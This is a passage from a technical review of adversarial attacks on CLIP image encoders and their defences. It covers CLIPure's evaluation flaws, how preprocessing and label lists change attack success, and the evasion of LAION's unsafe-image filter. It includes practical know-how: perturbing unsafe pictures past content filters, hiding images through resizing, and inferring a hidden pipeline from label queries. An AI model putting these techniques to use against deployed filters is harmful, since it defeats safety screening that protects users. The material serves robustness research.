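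For a content filter, the drop in accuracy on unusual photos may matter more than the gain in robustness, because most forbidden pictures have no adversarial perturbation and a hardened filter could miss more of them.

### Checking a gradient attack with a black-box attack

The robust accuracies above come from attacks that use the model's weights. An attacker with the weights can also run a black-box attack, so having the weights can't be a disadvantage. If a black-box attack fools the model on more images than a gradient attack with the same perturbation budget, the gradient attack has missed some successful perturbations within that budget.

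The usual reason is that the gradients were misleading. Part of the defence may block them, make them random or point them in a useless direction.

A black-box attack that finds nothing new is weaker evidence, because the attack may simply have been too weak.

Croce and colleagues made this check on a ConvNeXt-B that they had hardened with FARE. The encoder was given a reference picture and two others, and had to choose the one that people had judged more similar to the reference. The attacker could perturb the reference. With a budget of 4/255, the gradient attack lowered accuracy from 90.6% to 74.3%. They then ran Square Attack, the random search from section 3, with 5,000 queries per image, and it caused no additional errors. It also caused none with an L2 budget of 3, where the gradient attack had left accuracy at about 66%.

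Other checks supported this result. Raising the number of gradient steps from 100 to 1,000 didn't change accuracy at 4/255 and lowered it by half a point with the L2 budget. Increasing the budget on a TeCoA version eventually reduced its accuracy to zero, as it should if the gradients are useful.

The encoder's robustness on this task therefore seems genuine. There was little reason to doubt it, because FARE changes only the weights and adds no step that could interfere with the gradient. But the check covered only one encoder, and choosing between two pictures is a different task from picking one of 1,000 labels. Hardening also didn't reduce accuracy here, since the same encoder had agreed with people only 87.2% of the time before FARE.

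### CLIPure and the attack that failed

CLIPure "purifies" an image's embedding by moving it towards where the embeddings of ordinary images should lie, then compares it with the class prompts. It does not change CLIP's weights.

Zhang and colleagues proposed two versions of CLIPure. CLIPure-Cos moves the image embedding to raise its cosine similarity with a text that names no class, "a photo of a." CLIPure-Diff uses the part of OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2 that produces CLIP image embeddings. It adds noise to the embedding, measures how well the generator can predict that noise, and moves the embedding to improve the prediction. Both versions take ten steps. CLIPure-Cos takes 1.14 times as long as plain CLIP to classify an image, and CLIPure-Diff takes about 28 times as long.

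In the original tests with gradient attacks, CLIPure-Cos kept 91.1% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 and 72.6% on ImageNet at 4/255, while CLIPure-Diff kept 88.0% and 65.0%. Both seemed to lose almost no accuracy on clean images. Over 13 datasets, clean accuracy averaged 73.2% for CLIPure-Cos and 70.8% for CLIPure-Diff, compared with 73.1% for plain CLIP.

#### The missing derivatives

To attack the whole system, an attacker must know how the purified embedding responds to a change in the image. With $z_0$ for the original embedding, $z_{10}$ for the purified one and $L$ for the attacker's loss, the chain rule gives

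$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x}=\frac{\partial L}{\partial z_{10}}\cdot\frac{\partial z_{10}}{\partial z_9}\cdots\frac{\partial z_1}{\partial z_0}\cdot\frac{\partial z_0}{\partial x}$$

Each purification step already uses a gradient, so the factors in the middle require second derivatives. A setting in the code left these out, so the attack searched for harmful changes without accounting for how purification would respond to them. In the current version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues acknowledge the error in a note above the original results and discuss it in an appendix.

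A warning sign in the original results was that CLIPure-Cos's average robust accuracy fell only from 68.8% to 67.4% when the budget doubled from 2/255 to 4/255, while FARE's fell from 45.9% to 32.4%. On Stanford Cars, CLIPure-Diff's accuracy even rose slightly, from 65.9% to 66.3%, although the larger budget allows every change that the smaller one does.

#### Results under Square Attack

Zhang and colleagues repeated the evaluation with Square Attack at 8/255, using 512 images per dataset, but do not state the number of queries. The first and fifth numeric columns show clean accuracy, and the others show accuracy under attack.

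| Dataset | CLIP, clean | CLIP | TeCoA, as reported | CLIPure-Cos | CLIPure-Diff, clean | CLIPure-Diff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech-101 | 84.6% | 12.1% | 13.3% | 11.3% | 83.2% | 81.6% |
| Stanford Cars | 80.3% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 1.4% | 77.1% | 71.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 95.7% | 4.1% | 3.1% | 3.7% | 93.9% | 74.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 71.9% | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 63.1% | 45.5% |
| DTD (textures) | 54.5% | 0.6% | 0.6% | 1.0% | 53.9% | 42.4% |
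| EuroSAT | 65.4% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 59.6% | 30.7% |
| FGVC Aircraft | 32.8% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.2% | 31.6% | 20.9% |
| Flowers | 79.7% | 1.0% | 1.8% | 1.8% | 73.4% | 65.8% |
| ImageNet-R | 88.1% | 6.4% | 6.8% | 6.3% | 87.5% | 85.5% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 58.4% | 1.4% | 2.0% | 2.0% | 58.0% | 52.0% |
| PCAM (tissue samples) | 52.7% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 55.3% | 28.9% |
| Oxford Pets | 92.0% | 0.6% | 0.4% | 0.8% | 89.8% | 83.8% |
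| STL-10 | 99.2% | 19.9% | 19.9% | 17.8% | 98.2% | 95.5% |
| **Average** | 73.5% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 3.6% | 71.1% | 59.9% |

(The paper prints averages of 59.30% for CLIPure-Diff and 4.74% for TeCoA. The rows average 59.89% and 3.74%, which match its text.)

CLIPure-Cos protects CLIP no better than having no defence. For CIFAR-10, the paper reports 3.32% in its text and 3.71% in its table, a difference of two images.

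#### Why CLIPure-Cos does almost nothing

Zhang and colleagues trace the failure of CLIPure-Cos to its step size. With $u$ for the image's embedding and $b$ for the template's, both of length 1, each step is

$$u\leftarrow u+30\,\big(b-\cos(u,b)\,u\big)$$

after which the method rescales $u$ to length 1. A factor of 30 is so large that the embedding swings back and forth.

Suppose the embedding starts with a cosine similarity of 0.2 to the template. The first step raises this to 0.99. The second step overshoots in the other direction, leaving the embedding with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to its starting point. After ten steps, its similarity to the starting point is still 0.94, and it is about 0.87 times the original embedding plus 0.35 times the template.

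The template contains no class name, so adding some of it probably raises every class's score by a similar amount and rarely changes which class scores highest. Clean images therefore keep their correct labels, which explains the high clean accuracy, and attacked images keep their wrong ones.

#### The comparison with TeCoA

Zhang and colleagues report that CLIPure-Diff beats TeCoA by 56.15 points, but their figures for TeCoA are almost certainly wrong. They give FARE and TeCoA identical clean accuracy on all 13 datasets, although the two are trained with different losses. These accuracies also match CLIPure-Cos's exactly and differ from plain CLIP's by at most one image per dataset. They average 73.45%, but elsewhere in the same paper the average clean accuracy is 54.2% for TeCoA and 61.1% for FARE.

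The accuracy figures under attack also look wrong. In another of the paper's tests at 8/255, a gradient attack left TeCoA with 10.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10, while Square Attack supposedly left it with 3.1%. If both figures are right, TeCoA's gradients are misleading, but it is more likely that the researchers never loaded the hardened weights and tested the ordinary CLIP encoder under all three names.

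The table therefore can't show how robust TeCoA or FARE is to Square Attack. The comparison of CLIPure-Diff with undefended CLIP (59.9% versus 3.6%) doesn't have this problem.

#### Is CLIPure-Diff robust?

CLIPure-Diff clearly makes Square Attack less effective, but it helps much less on some datasets than on others. On PCAM, which has only two classes, CLIPure-Diff's accuracy under attack is well below the 50% expected from guessing.

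Zhang and colleagues also tested it with BPDA, an attack that runs the defence normally but, when it computes the gradient, treats the defence as if it returned its input unchanged. CLIPure-Diff's robust accuracy fell to 0.1%. Harmful changes therefore exist for almost every image, and Square Attack failed to find most of them. (Another table in the paper still gives 94.6% for CLIPure-Diff under BPDA. It probably dates from before the correction.)

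Randomness may be the reason. CLIPure-Diff adds fresh noise each time it purifies an embedding, so the same image can get different scores. With noisy scores, Square Attack will sometimes keep a useless change or reject a good one. An attacker with enough queries could test each candidate several times and average the scores. We don't know how many queries Square Attack had, so we can't tell how much of the 59.9% would remain if it had more.

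The attacker may not need many queries. CLIPure runs on public models, so someone who suspects that a service uses it could build a copy, run BPDA against the copy and upload only the finished image. Zhang and colleagues' conclusion that CLIPure-Diff "remains effective against black-box threats" is too broad, because their evidence covers one query-based attack and no transfer attacks.

### Attackers who know CLIP but not the defence

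A test-time defence can look robust if its designers assume that the attacker has CLIP's weights but doesn't know about the defence. The test is then effectively a transfer attack with undefended CLIP as the surrogate.

Attacking a defended system with perturbations made for plain CLIP is realistic, since many services use a public encoder and keep the rest of their system private. A defence that withstands this attack disrupts those perturbations, but it may still fail against others, because the attack doesn't search for perturbations that survive the defence. Square Attack does this without any knowledge of the defence, by sending every query through the whole system.

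Croce and colleagues attacked a content filter with and without access to its classifier. LAION, the group behind the LAION-2B collection, filters unsafe pictures with a small classifier on top of CLIP ViT-L/14. With access only to the encoder, the attacker moved each unsafe picture's embedding towards those of 16 harmless pictures, changing no pixel value by more than 8/255. The share of unsafe pictures that the filter caught fell from 99.6% to 28.2%. When the attacker also had the classifier, it fell to zero.

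So keeping the classifier secret saved the filter on about a quarter of the pictures, although most of the attacks worked without it.

They also built a filter from their FARE-hardened ConvNeXt-B. The filter gives each picture the label of the most similar one in a set of 1,000 labelled examples. It caught 98.4% of unsafe pictures before the attack and 82.8% after, but this attacker didn't have the labelled examples. The improvement over LAION's filter is large, but it is unclear how much of it would remain against an attacker who had the examples.

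Using both filters together raised the share of unsafe pictures caught under attack to 91.0%. The combination apparently blocks a picture if either filter flags it, which makes it easier for an attacker to get other people's harmless uploads blocked. When the attacker perturbed safe pictures to look unsafe, the combined filter let only 9.3% through, compared with 56.4% for the hardened filter alone.

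### Larger changes and visible text

Most of the hardened models were trained against changes of up to 4/255, or about 0.016. Many of the black-box attacks in sections 3 and 4 had a limit of 0.05, about three times as large. In Zhang and colleagues' gradient tests on CIFAR-10, TeCoA-4's robust accuracy was 37.1% at 4/255 and 10.0% at 8/255, and FARE-4's was 34.6% and 8.5%, though the tests at the two limits used different attacks. At 0.05, a good gradient attack would probably reduce both models' accuracy to near zero, and a black-box attack with enough queries might reduce it almost as much.

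Hardening may do more against artificial pictures like SPOOK's white canvas with dots. Croce and colleagues started from a grey image and used gradients to maximise the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a real photo. The result looked like noise with ordinary CLIP but was a recognisable version of the photo with the FARE-hardened encoder. If a hardened encoder only matches a picture to a target it resembles, a few hundred dots are unlikely to be enough. Running SPOOK's search on a hardened encoder would test this.

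Written words are likely to remain a problem, because a model can resist faint perturbations and still recognize text in an image. Wang and colleagues connected Delta-CLIP to a language model, trained the combination on perturbed images as well, and then attacked it to make it produce a chosen sentence. With changes of up to 16/255, parts of that sentence began to appear as visible text in the perturbations, apparently because adding text was the most effective way for the gradient attack to fool the hardened model. Wang and colleagues suggest adding images with misleading text to the training data.

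## How preprocessing changes the result

Many of the attacks in the previous sections started from images already at the encoder's input size. A real service usually receives a file of some other size and converts it. This conversion can remove an attack's effect, weaken it or occasionally produce most of it.

The effect of preprocessing varies widely. In a large benchmark of transfer attacks on ordinary classifiers, restoring each model's normal preprocessing stopped the attack on fewer than 2% of images. In a test on face recognition, changing how the system crops faces cut one attack's success rate from 100% to 22%. No one seems to have run the same black-box attack on one CLIP encoder with several preprocessing pipelines, so for contrastive models we have to rely on arithmetic and results from other systems.

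### From file to encoder

OpenAI's preprocessing code for CLIP ViT-B/32 has five steps:

1. Decode the file into an array of pixels, each with a red, green and blue value from 0 to 255. A JPEG file has already lost some fine detail by this point.
2. Resize the picture so that its shorter side is 224 pixels long.
3. Crop it to the central 224 × 224 pixels.
4. Divide every value by 255, so that the values run from 0 to 1.
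5. Normalise the values by subtracting an average for each colour and dividing by a standard deviation of about 0.27.

Image files store pixel values as whole numbers, and resizing normally rounds to whole numbers again. An attack that relies on fractional values can lose its effect at either step. In section 4, for example, ten queries located the decision boundary to within about 0.001. Neighbouring levels in a file are 1/255 apart, or about 0.004, so someone who can only upload files can't move an image along that line that precisely. HopSkipJump's median change of 0.007 after 20,000 queries is less than two levels.

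### A photo of 1,000 by 750 pixels

Resizing the short side of such a photo from 750 to 224 pixels shrinks it by a factor of about 3.35 in each direction, so each preprocessed pixel represents 3.35², or about 11.2, original ones. The resized photo is 299 pixels wide and the crop keeps 224 of them, so a quarter of the photo never reaches the encoder.

Suppose resizing averages about 11.2 original pixels into each preprocessed pixel. If the attacker changes one original pixel from black to white, the preprocessed pixel changes by 255/11.2, or about 23 levels out of 255. To change it completely, he has to change all 11 or so original pixels, and to change a 4 × 4 square of preprocessed pixels, he has to change about 179. If he can change only 16 original pixels, he can fully control only one or two preprocessed ones.

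CLIP's code resizes images with bicubic interpolation, which also gives small weights, some of them negative, to pixels farther away. The largest effect one original pixel can have is about the same as with simple averaging.

Averaging weakens fine noise the most. If the attacker randomly raises or lowers every original value by 0.05, most of the changes cancel, and the typical change after resizing is only 0.05/√11.2, or about 0.015. Coloured squares much wider than three or four original pixels keep nearly their full strength, so resizing should weaken Square Attack less than attacks that change each pixel independently.

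All these numbers depend on the pipeline. The table gives them for four ways of preparing the same photo.

| Pipeline | Original pixels per preprocessed pixel | Effect of one original pixel, in levels | Share of the photo discarded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short side to 224, then crop to 224 × 224 | 11.2 | 23 | 25% |
| Short side to 256, then crop to 224 × 224 | 8.6 | 30 | 43% |
| Resize directly to 224 × 224 | 14.9 | 17 | None |
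| Resize directly to 336 × 336 | 6.6 | 38 | None |

A model can use more than one of these pipelines. *An Inverse Scaling Law for CLIP Training* (2023), which introduced the CLIPA models, used the second pipeline for 224-pixel inputs and the fourth for 336-pixel inputs. The first two pipelines would crop out a sticky note in the leftmost eighth of the photo, so it would have no effect, but the other two would pass it to the encoder.

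### Resizing that skips pixels

*Downscaling Attack and Defense* (2020) points out that many resizing algorithms read only a few of the original pixels. Nearest-neighbour resizing copies single pixels without averaging them with their neighbours, so in the first pipeline above it would read only about 50,000 of the photo's 750,000 pixels, or 6.7%. Bilinear resizing blends the four nearest pixels. It still leaves out about 64% of pixels unless the software also applies antialiasing, which widens the area it averages over.

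This allows an attacker to hide one picture inside another by changing only the pixels that the algorithm will read. At full size the file looks much like the original, but the encoder receives the hidden picture. *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning* (2023) describes the attacker's task as finding the smallest change that makes one picture turn into another when shrunk. *Downscaling Attack and Defense* shows a file that turns into two completely different pictures when resized to two different sizes.

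The encoder correctly labels the picture it receives, so hardening it, as in section 7, would not help. A success rate for this attack would measure the resizing code's robustness rather than the model's.

The resizing code often depends on the software framework. According to *On the Detection of Image-Scaling Attacks in Machine Learning*, Caffe uses the OpenCV library, PyTorch uses Pillow and TensorFlow uses its own code. The demonstration in *Downscaling Attack and Defense* used TensorFlow's default settings. Pillow's bilinear and bicubic methods average over a wider area when they shrink a picture, so they would probably blur the hidden picture into the visible one. Two services with identical CLIP weights could therefore respond very differently to the same file.

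An attacker can also search for weaknesses in the resizing and the model at once. *Rethinking Image-Scaling Attacks* describes a label-only attack that does this and reports that most existing defences against image-scaling attacks don't stop it.

### Attacking the file or the preprocessed image

Earlier pixel attacks usually changed the original image. Botocan and colleagues changed the preprocessed image instead, so that differences between pipelines would not be mistaken for differences between models. ImageNet photos come in many sizes, and ALIGN takes a larger input than the other models in their study, so changing the same 16 pixels in the original file would have affected each model and each photo differently.

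This is a sensible way to compare encoders, but it assumes that the attacker can supply the preprocessed image. That is fairly easy, because the resizing and cropping in OpenAI's code leave a 224 × 224 pixel image unchanged. The attacker can shrink the photo to that size, run the attack on it and upload the result as a PNG file, which preserves every pixel value exactly. If a pipeline resizes to 256 pixels and then crops to 224, the attacker can add a 16-pixel border on each side for the crop to remove.

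He has to know the pipeline to do this, and the uploaded picture is tiny. Someone trying to get a picture past a content filter may not mind, but the seller from section 1 needs a product photo that looks good to customers. He would have to work backwards from the 224 × 224 image to a full-size file that shrinks to it. Such a file usually exists, since he can adjust about 11 original pixels for each preprocessed one, but to find it he needs to know exactly how the service resizes images. The attack would also change about 179 pixels of the file instead of 16.

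The success rates in section 2 therefore apply to an attacker who knows the preprocessing pipeline or can bypass it. If the attacker prepares the 16 pixels without knowing how the service will resize the image, the success rate will probably be lower.

Juuti and colleagues note that earlier black-box studies typically left out preprocessing. Their own attacker knew neither the model's input size nor its resizing method, but still produced a targeted adversarial example against Google Cloud Vision with about 500 queries. An attacker who can query the real system can check whether his changes survive its preprocessing, even if he doesn't know what it is. One example isn't enough to estimate how often this works.

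### The same budget in different units

#### Counting pixels

One pixel is 1/1,024 (0.098%) of a 32 × 32 image and 0.002% of a 224 × 224 image. Botocan and colleagues give 10.24% for the smaller image, which is about a hundred times too high.

The correct figures still differ by a factor of 49. If a service enlarges a 32 × 32 image to 224 × 224, each pixel becomes a 7 × 7 block. So the one-pixel attack on CIFAR-10 in section 2 changed a larger share of the image than any of Botocan and colleagues' attacks on CLIP, which changed at most 16 of 50,176 pixels.

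SPOOK's figure of 0.29% for its dots counts colour values instead of pixels. Since the search chose these values at random, nearly all of them must belong to different pixels, so the search changed almost 0.9% of the pixels. That is about 27 times Botocan and colleagues' largest budget. *Sparse and Imperceivable Adversarial Attacks* (2019) counts a pixel once even if all three of its colours change. Its score-based attack tries eight colours at each pixel, with red, green and blue each set to either zero or the maximum.

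#### Measuring the size of the change

An L2 budget depends on the size of the image. Changing every value by 0.05 gives an L2 size of 19.4 for a 224 × 224 image and 75 for the 1,000 × 750 photo.

An L-infinity budget depends on the scale of the pixel values but not on the image size. The table converts some budgets to levels in an ordinary image file.

| Stated limit | Scale of the values | Limit in levels out of 255 |
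|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 0 to 1 | 8 |
| 0.05 | 0 to 1 | 12.75 |
| 0.05 | −1 to 1 | 6.4 |
| 0.05 | After CLIP's normalisation | 3.3 to 3.5 |

The last row is a range because CLIP divides red by 0.269, green by 0.261 and blue by 0.276. Depending on the row, "0.05" can mean less than half the common limit of 8/255 or more than one and a half times that limit. Image files can't store a change of 12.75 levels, so an attacker who uploads files has to stop at 12 or slightly exceed the limit with 13.

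Some attacks compute a perturbation on one scale and apply it on another. *Sparse and Transferable Universal Singular Vectors Attack* (2024) computes its perturbation on normalised images but adds it to test images before normalising them. With the usual ImageNet constants, normalisation then makes the perturbation about 4.4 times as large. Reproducing such an attack requires knowing which scale the stated perturbation size refers to.

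### How much preprocessing weakens attacks

#### Transfer attacks on ordinary classifiers

In *Towards Evaluating Transfer-based Attacks Systematically, Practically, and Fairly*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) found that earlier studies had often fed perturbed images into the target model without preprocessing, or had only resized them. They measured the effect of restoring each target's default preprocessing, which for a ResNet-50 meant resizing the perturbed image to 256 × 256 and cropping it to 224 × 224.

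The test used 5,000 ImageNet photos that all the target models labelled correctly before the attack. A simple gradient attack generated the perturbations on a ResNet-50, with a limit of 8/255. Average accuracy under attack was 86.16% without the default preprocessing and 87.79% with it. The attack's success rate therefore fell from 13.8% to 12.2%, a relative drop of about an eighth. Li and colleagues report similar results for other surrogates and attacks.

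The targets were ordinary classifiers, but this kind of perturbation should also remain mostly effective against CLIP if CLIP's pipeline only enlarges or crops the image slightly. The result applies less to attacks on full-size photos, where averaging removes much of the fine detail, or to attacks that change only a few pixels.

#### Crops in face recognition

A face-recognition system finds the face in a photo, crops the photo around it, resizes the crop and computes an embedding. It then compares embeddings by cosine similarity, much as CLIP does. In *Investigating Adversarial Robustness against Preprocessing used in Blackbox Face Recognition*, Croft, Du and colleagues (2025) gave the attacker the recognition model's weights but not the system's preprocessing. They used 3,000 photos of 300 people and counted an attack as successful if the system no longer matched the altered photo to the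 right person.

When the attacker and the system used the same program to find faces, all three attacks succeeded at least 99% of the time. When they used different programs, the result depended on how similar the crops were. The LowKey attack, prepared with the face detector MTCNN, succeeded 98% to 99% of the time on systems using two programs that crop faces in much the same way. When prepared with Centerface or MediaPipe, it succeeded only 22% of the time on a system that used OpenCV's face detector.

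Changing the interpolation method usually made little difference. For example, a photo altered by LowKey using bilinear resizing had a cosine similarity to the original between −0.47 and −0.56 under all four methods tested.

Croft and colleagues conclude that interpolation has no significant effect, but their results include one clear exception. When they prepared the MIM attack with nearest-neighbour resizing and the system used any of the other three methods, the altered photo's similarity to the original was 0.99, so the attack did almost nothing. One likely reason is that the attack changed only the pixels that nearest-neighbour resizing reads, and the other methods averaged these with their unchanged neighbours. That can't be the whole explanation, because the similarity was still 0.87 when the system also used nearest-neighbour resizing.

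Mismatched crops probably matter less for CLIP. Its pipelines don't search for an object, and every centre crop has the same midpoint. In the example photo, resizing the short side to 256 instead of 224 makes objects about 14% larger, and resizing directly to a square makes them a quarter narrower relative to their height. These differences are smaller than those between some of the face crops.

An attacker can also prepare for several pipelines at once. Croft and colleagues averaged the attack's loss over nine versions of each photo (five different face crops and four random resizings). This raised LowKey's success rate from 66% to 90% when the attacker used MTCNN and the system used OpenCV. The sliding crops in section 5 work for much the same reason.

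#### JPEG compression

Websites often compress uploaded pictures. In *How stealthy is stealthy?*, Panebianco, D'Onghia and colleagues (2025) attacked an ordinary classifier that returned confidence scores, trying to make it label photos of cats as dogs. They allowed changes of up to 0.1, then compressed the finished images as JPEGs.

An image "survived" if the classifier's confidence in "dog" fell by less than 0.05. The survival rate was 15.3% for Square Attack and 2.0% for SimBA, which tests one small change at a time. It was 18.7% for ECLIPSE, Panebianco and colleagues' own attack, which blurs its gradient estimates to make the perturbation smoother.

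This standard is strict: an image whose score for "dog" fell from 0.60 to 0.52 would still fool the classifier but would not count as a survivor. The median loss, a better measure of the damage, was 0.50 for Square Attack and SimBA but only 0.15 for ECLIPSE. Smoothing therefore helped much more than the similar survival rates for ECLIPSE and Square Attack suggest.

Panebianco and colleagues and SPOOK's designers compressed images only after the attack was complete, so an attacker who searches through the service's real upload system might do better. Someone preparing a transfer attack could compress the image between steps, or keep altering it after it first fools the model to leave a safety margin.

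### What the pipeline does to CLIP without an attack

Changing the preprocessing also changes CLIP's results on ordinary photos. *EVA-CLIP-18B* (2024) compared direct resizing with resizing the short side and cropping. The table gives the share of searches in which a correct match ranked first.

| Model and task | Resize and crop | Direct resize |
|---|---|---|
| EVA-CLIP-18B, finding captions on Flickr30K | 95.4% | 96.7% |
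| EVA-CLIP-18B, finding captions on COCO | 72.8% | 73.6% |
| DFN5B-CLIP-H/14+, finding captions on Flickr30K | 92.3% | 93.6% |
| DFN5B-CLIP-H/14+, finding captions on COCO | 70.6% | 71.8% |

Direct resizing was better every time, probably because captions often mention things near the edge of a photo. (The paper's overall average for EVA-CLIP-18B rises from 86.7% to 87.8%, but the first figure seems to be a misprint, since the individual results average 87.3%.)

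The differences are small, but they can distort a robustness figure. *EVA-CLIP-18B* reports retrieval results with direct resizing and, for other tasks, reports results from whichever method did better. Combining a clean accuracy from a paper like this with an attack success rate measured through another pipeline gives a robust accuracy that does not apply to either pipeline.

Cropping can also cause mistakes by itself. *ImageNet-Hard* (2023) shows a drawing of an animal whose body extends beyond the standard crop. A model can label it correctly only after zooming out. The study found that CLIP generally does well without depending much on a particular zoom level, so such cases are probably uncommon.

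JPEG compression can lower CLIP's performance even on unattacked images. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (2023) tested every image encoder from the original CLIP paper on CIFAR-10, using 10,000 images at each quality setting. Average precision fell for all of them as the quality dropped from the original to 75, 50 and 25. Some of CLIP's errors on compressed attacked images may therefore come from the compression. Testing CLIP on compressed, unattacked copies of the same images would show how many.

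Results on CIFAR-10 probably overstate the problem. JPEG compresses an image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so a 32 × 32 CIFAR-10 image has only 16 blocks, and CLIP's preprocessing enlarges each one to 56 × 56 pixels. The same preprocessing shrinks the blocks in the 1,000 × 750 photo to less than three pixels across.

None of these three studies tested how changing the pipeline affects an adversarial attack. A direct test would use a few hundred full-size photos and one set of CLIP weights, and run the same attack through each of the four pipelines in the earlier table, with and without antialiasing. It would also need to compare an attacker who can query the whole system with one who prepares images for the wrong pipeline.

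### Working out a hidden pipeline

A service can keep its pipeline secret, but an attacker who sees only labels can still work it out by testing guesses.

The method starts with two photos that get different labels and changes the first into the second, one colour value at a time. The label changes at some point, so a binary search can find two neighbouring images with different labels that differ in only one value. A second search reduces that difference to a single level. For photos of 1,000 × 750 pixels, the first search takes about 22 queries and the second takes eight.

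Both images now lie almost exactly on the decision boundary, on opposite sides. Nearly any further change that reaches the encoder will push both to the same side, so one of the labels will change.

This makes the pair a sensitive test. To check whether the service crops away the left and right eighths of the photo, the attacker fills those strips with noise in both images. If he is right, the noise never reaches the encoder and neither label changes. If the service keeps part of the strips, one label will probably change. He can find the crop in about nine guesses, or 18 queries, by halving the range of possible widths each time. For resizing, he makes changes that would cancel out under the method he suspects and checks whether they do.

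Crops alone would take about 50 queries, or somewhat more if the attacker repeats some tests. The attacker needs to do this only once and can use the result in every later attack on the service.

Knowing the pipeline should help label-only attacks a great deal. The attacker can search in the preprocessed image, which has 150,528 colour values compared with 2.25 million in the full-size photo, and convert the result back to a full-size file. With 100 random changes, HopSkipJump's estimate of the boundary's direction has a cosine of about 0.02 with the true direction in the smaller image, but about 0.005 in the full-size photo. A robustness test that gives the attacker full-size photos and no information about the pipeline may therefore mostly measure how inefficient the attacker's search is.

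## How datasets, labels and metrics change the result

Two studies can attack the same encoder with the same preprocessing and still get very different success rates. An encoder becomes a zero-shot classifier only once researchers choose the labels and prompt wording. They also choose which images to attack and what counts as a success.

Only part of Botocan and colleagues' ranking of ALIGN, AltCLIP, CLIP and GroupViT holds up after accounting for these choices and for chance. Their claim that contrastive models are less robust than ordinary ImageNet classifiers has better support, but only for attackers who can query the model.

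### How the label list changes the margin

Schlarmann and colleagues define a zero-shot classifier for a fixed set of prompts. Changing the prompts changes the classifier's decision boundaries, although the model's weights stay the same.

Suppose a system has only the labels "dog" and "cat". The dog photo from section 1 has a cosine of 0.30 with "dog" and 0.22 with "cat", a gap of 0.08. Adding "wolf", with a cosine of 0.27, cuts the gap between the top two labels to 0.03, and adding "husky", with a cosine of 0.29, cuts it to 0.01.

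The attacker's task doesn't become eight times easier, however. Prompts for similar classes have similar embeddings, so a change to the image tends to move both cosines together. With $u$ for the image's embedding and $v_y$ and $v_k$ for the embeddings of the correct label and a rival, all of length 1, the distance from $u$ to the boundary between the two labels is

$$D_k=\frac{u\cdot v_y-u\cdot v_k}{\|v_y-v_k\|_2},\qquad \|v_y-v_k\|_2=\sqrt{2-2\,v_y\cdot v_k}$$

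The table works this out with invented cosines between the prompts.

| Rival label | Gap to "dog" | Cosine between the two prompts | Distance to the boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.08 | 0.80 | 0.126 |
| Wolf | 0.03 | 0.90 | 0.067 |
| Husky | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.032 |

The nearest boundary is now a quarter as far away as it was with "cat" alone.

Adding a wrong label to the list can never protect an image from an untargeted attack. If a perturbed photo of a dog already matches "cat" better than "dog", it still does when the list also contains "wolf". But the extra label can make a targeted attack harder, because an image meant to pass as a cat must then also match "cat" better than "wolf".

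A reported untargeted success rate can still fall when the label list grows. Researchers usually leave out images that the model mislabels before the attack, and a longer list causes the model to mislabel some images that it had only narrowly labeled correctly, so these drop out of the sample. Robust accuracy avoids this problem when it is measured over all images.

ImageNet's 1,000 classes include more than 100 breeds of dog. An attack that changes the predicted label from one breed to another counts as much as one that changes it from a dog to a lorry, although only the second would matter to most users.

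### Ten labels and 1,000 labels

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Zero-Shot Robustness of Multimodal Foundation Models*, printed the name of a random wrong class on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet images, then measured how often CLIP chose that class.

| CLIP encoder | Printed class chosen, CIFAR-10 | Printed class chosen, ImageNet | ImageNet accuracy without text | ImageNet accuracy with text |
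|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 99.4% | 40.4% | 59.9% | 22.6% |
| ResNet-50x16 | 97.9% | 50.2% | 70.7% | 28.0% |
| ViT-B/32 | 77.5% | 13.1% | 63.4% | 45.1% |
| ViT-B/16 | 89.8% | 25.1% | 66.9% | 45.6% |

As expected, the targeted attack worked far better with CIFAR-10's ten labels than with ImageNet's 1,000, but the images differed too. CIFAR-10's images are much smaller, and Wang and colleagues put the word in four places on them and in eight on the ImageNet photos. A cleaner test would use the same ImageNet photos with lists of 10, 100 and 1,000 labels.

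The ranking of the study's six CLIP encoders also depends on the metric. ViT-B/16 chose the printed class almost twice as often as ViT-B/32, yet the two were equally accurate on the altered photos. ResNet-50x16 had the highest targeted success, meaning it chose the printed class most often, but it also had the third-highest accuracy.

### Prompt wording

CLIP's designers wrote 80 prompt templates for ImageNet and averaged their embeddings. Wang and colleagues compared these templates with prompts that a program had optimised for accuracy. They attacked both versions with NES and SPSA, two score-based methods that estimate the gradient, and limited perturbations to 8/255.

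Across six encoders and two attacks, the learned prompts raised accuracy under attack in eight cases and lowered it in four. The largest change was 3.7 points. With 1,000 images, each figure has a margin of error of about three points, so the learned prompts had little clear effect. Wang and colleagues conclude that the image encoder matters much more than the prompts. They did not look for prompts that resist attacks, which might do better.

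Prompts can change a robustness figure by changing clean accuracy. Botocan and colleagues measured 56.0% clean accuracy for CLIP ViT-B/32 with the single template "a photo of", while Wang and colleagues measured 63.4% with 80 templates. The prompts and class names probably explain most of this difference, since OpenAI released only one set of weights for that encoder.

*Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) varied the class names and the number of prompt templates, from 1 to 80, and tested CLIP on unaltered photos from other datasets. Some prompts raised CLIP's score for robustness relative to its accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photos, but only because they lowered that accuracy. Mixing CLIP's answers with random guesses had the same effect, so a model can score higher on this kind of measure just by becoming less accurate.

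### The choice of images

*CLAP* (2023) reports results for CLIP on four datasets under the same gradient attack, with 20 steps and a limit of 0.031. CLIP's accuracy under this attack ranged from 2.0% to 29.1% across the datasets. Under a weaker one-step attack, it ranged from 43.6% to 86.8%. The order of the datasets also changed with the attack, as CLIP's second-best dataset under the one-step attack was its worst under the 20-step attack.

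Botocan and colleagues used ImageNet's test images to avoid images from the models' training data. It is safe to assume that the two classifiers were not trained on these images, but not that the contrastive models weren't, because their training images came from across the web. Wang and colleagues searched YFCC100M, a public collection that overlaps with CLIP's training data, for near-copies of test images. When they removed the matching images from ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the same classes, CLIP's accuracy fell. Nobody seems to have checked whether images in a model's training data are also harder to attack.

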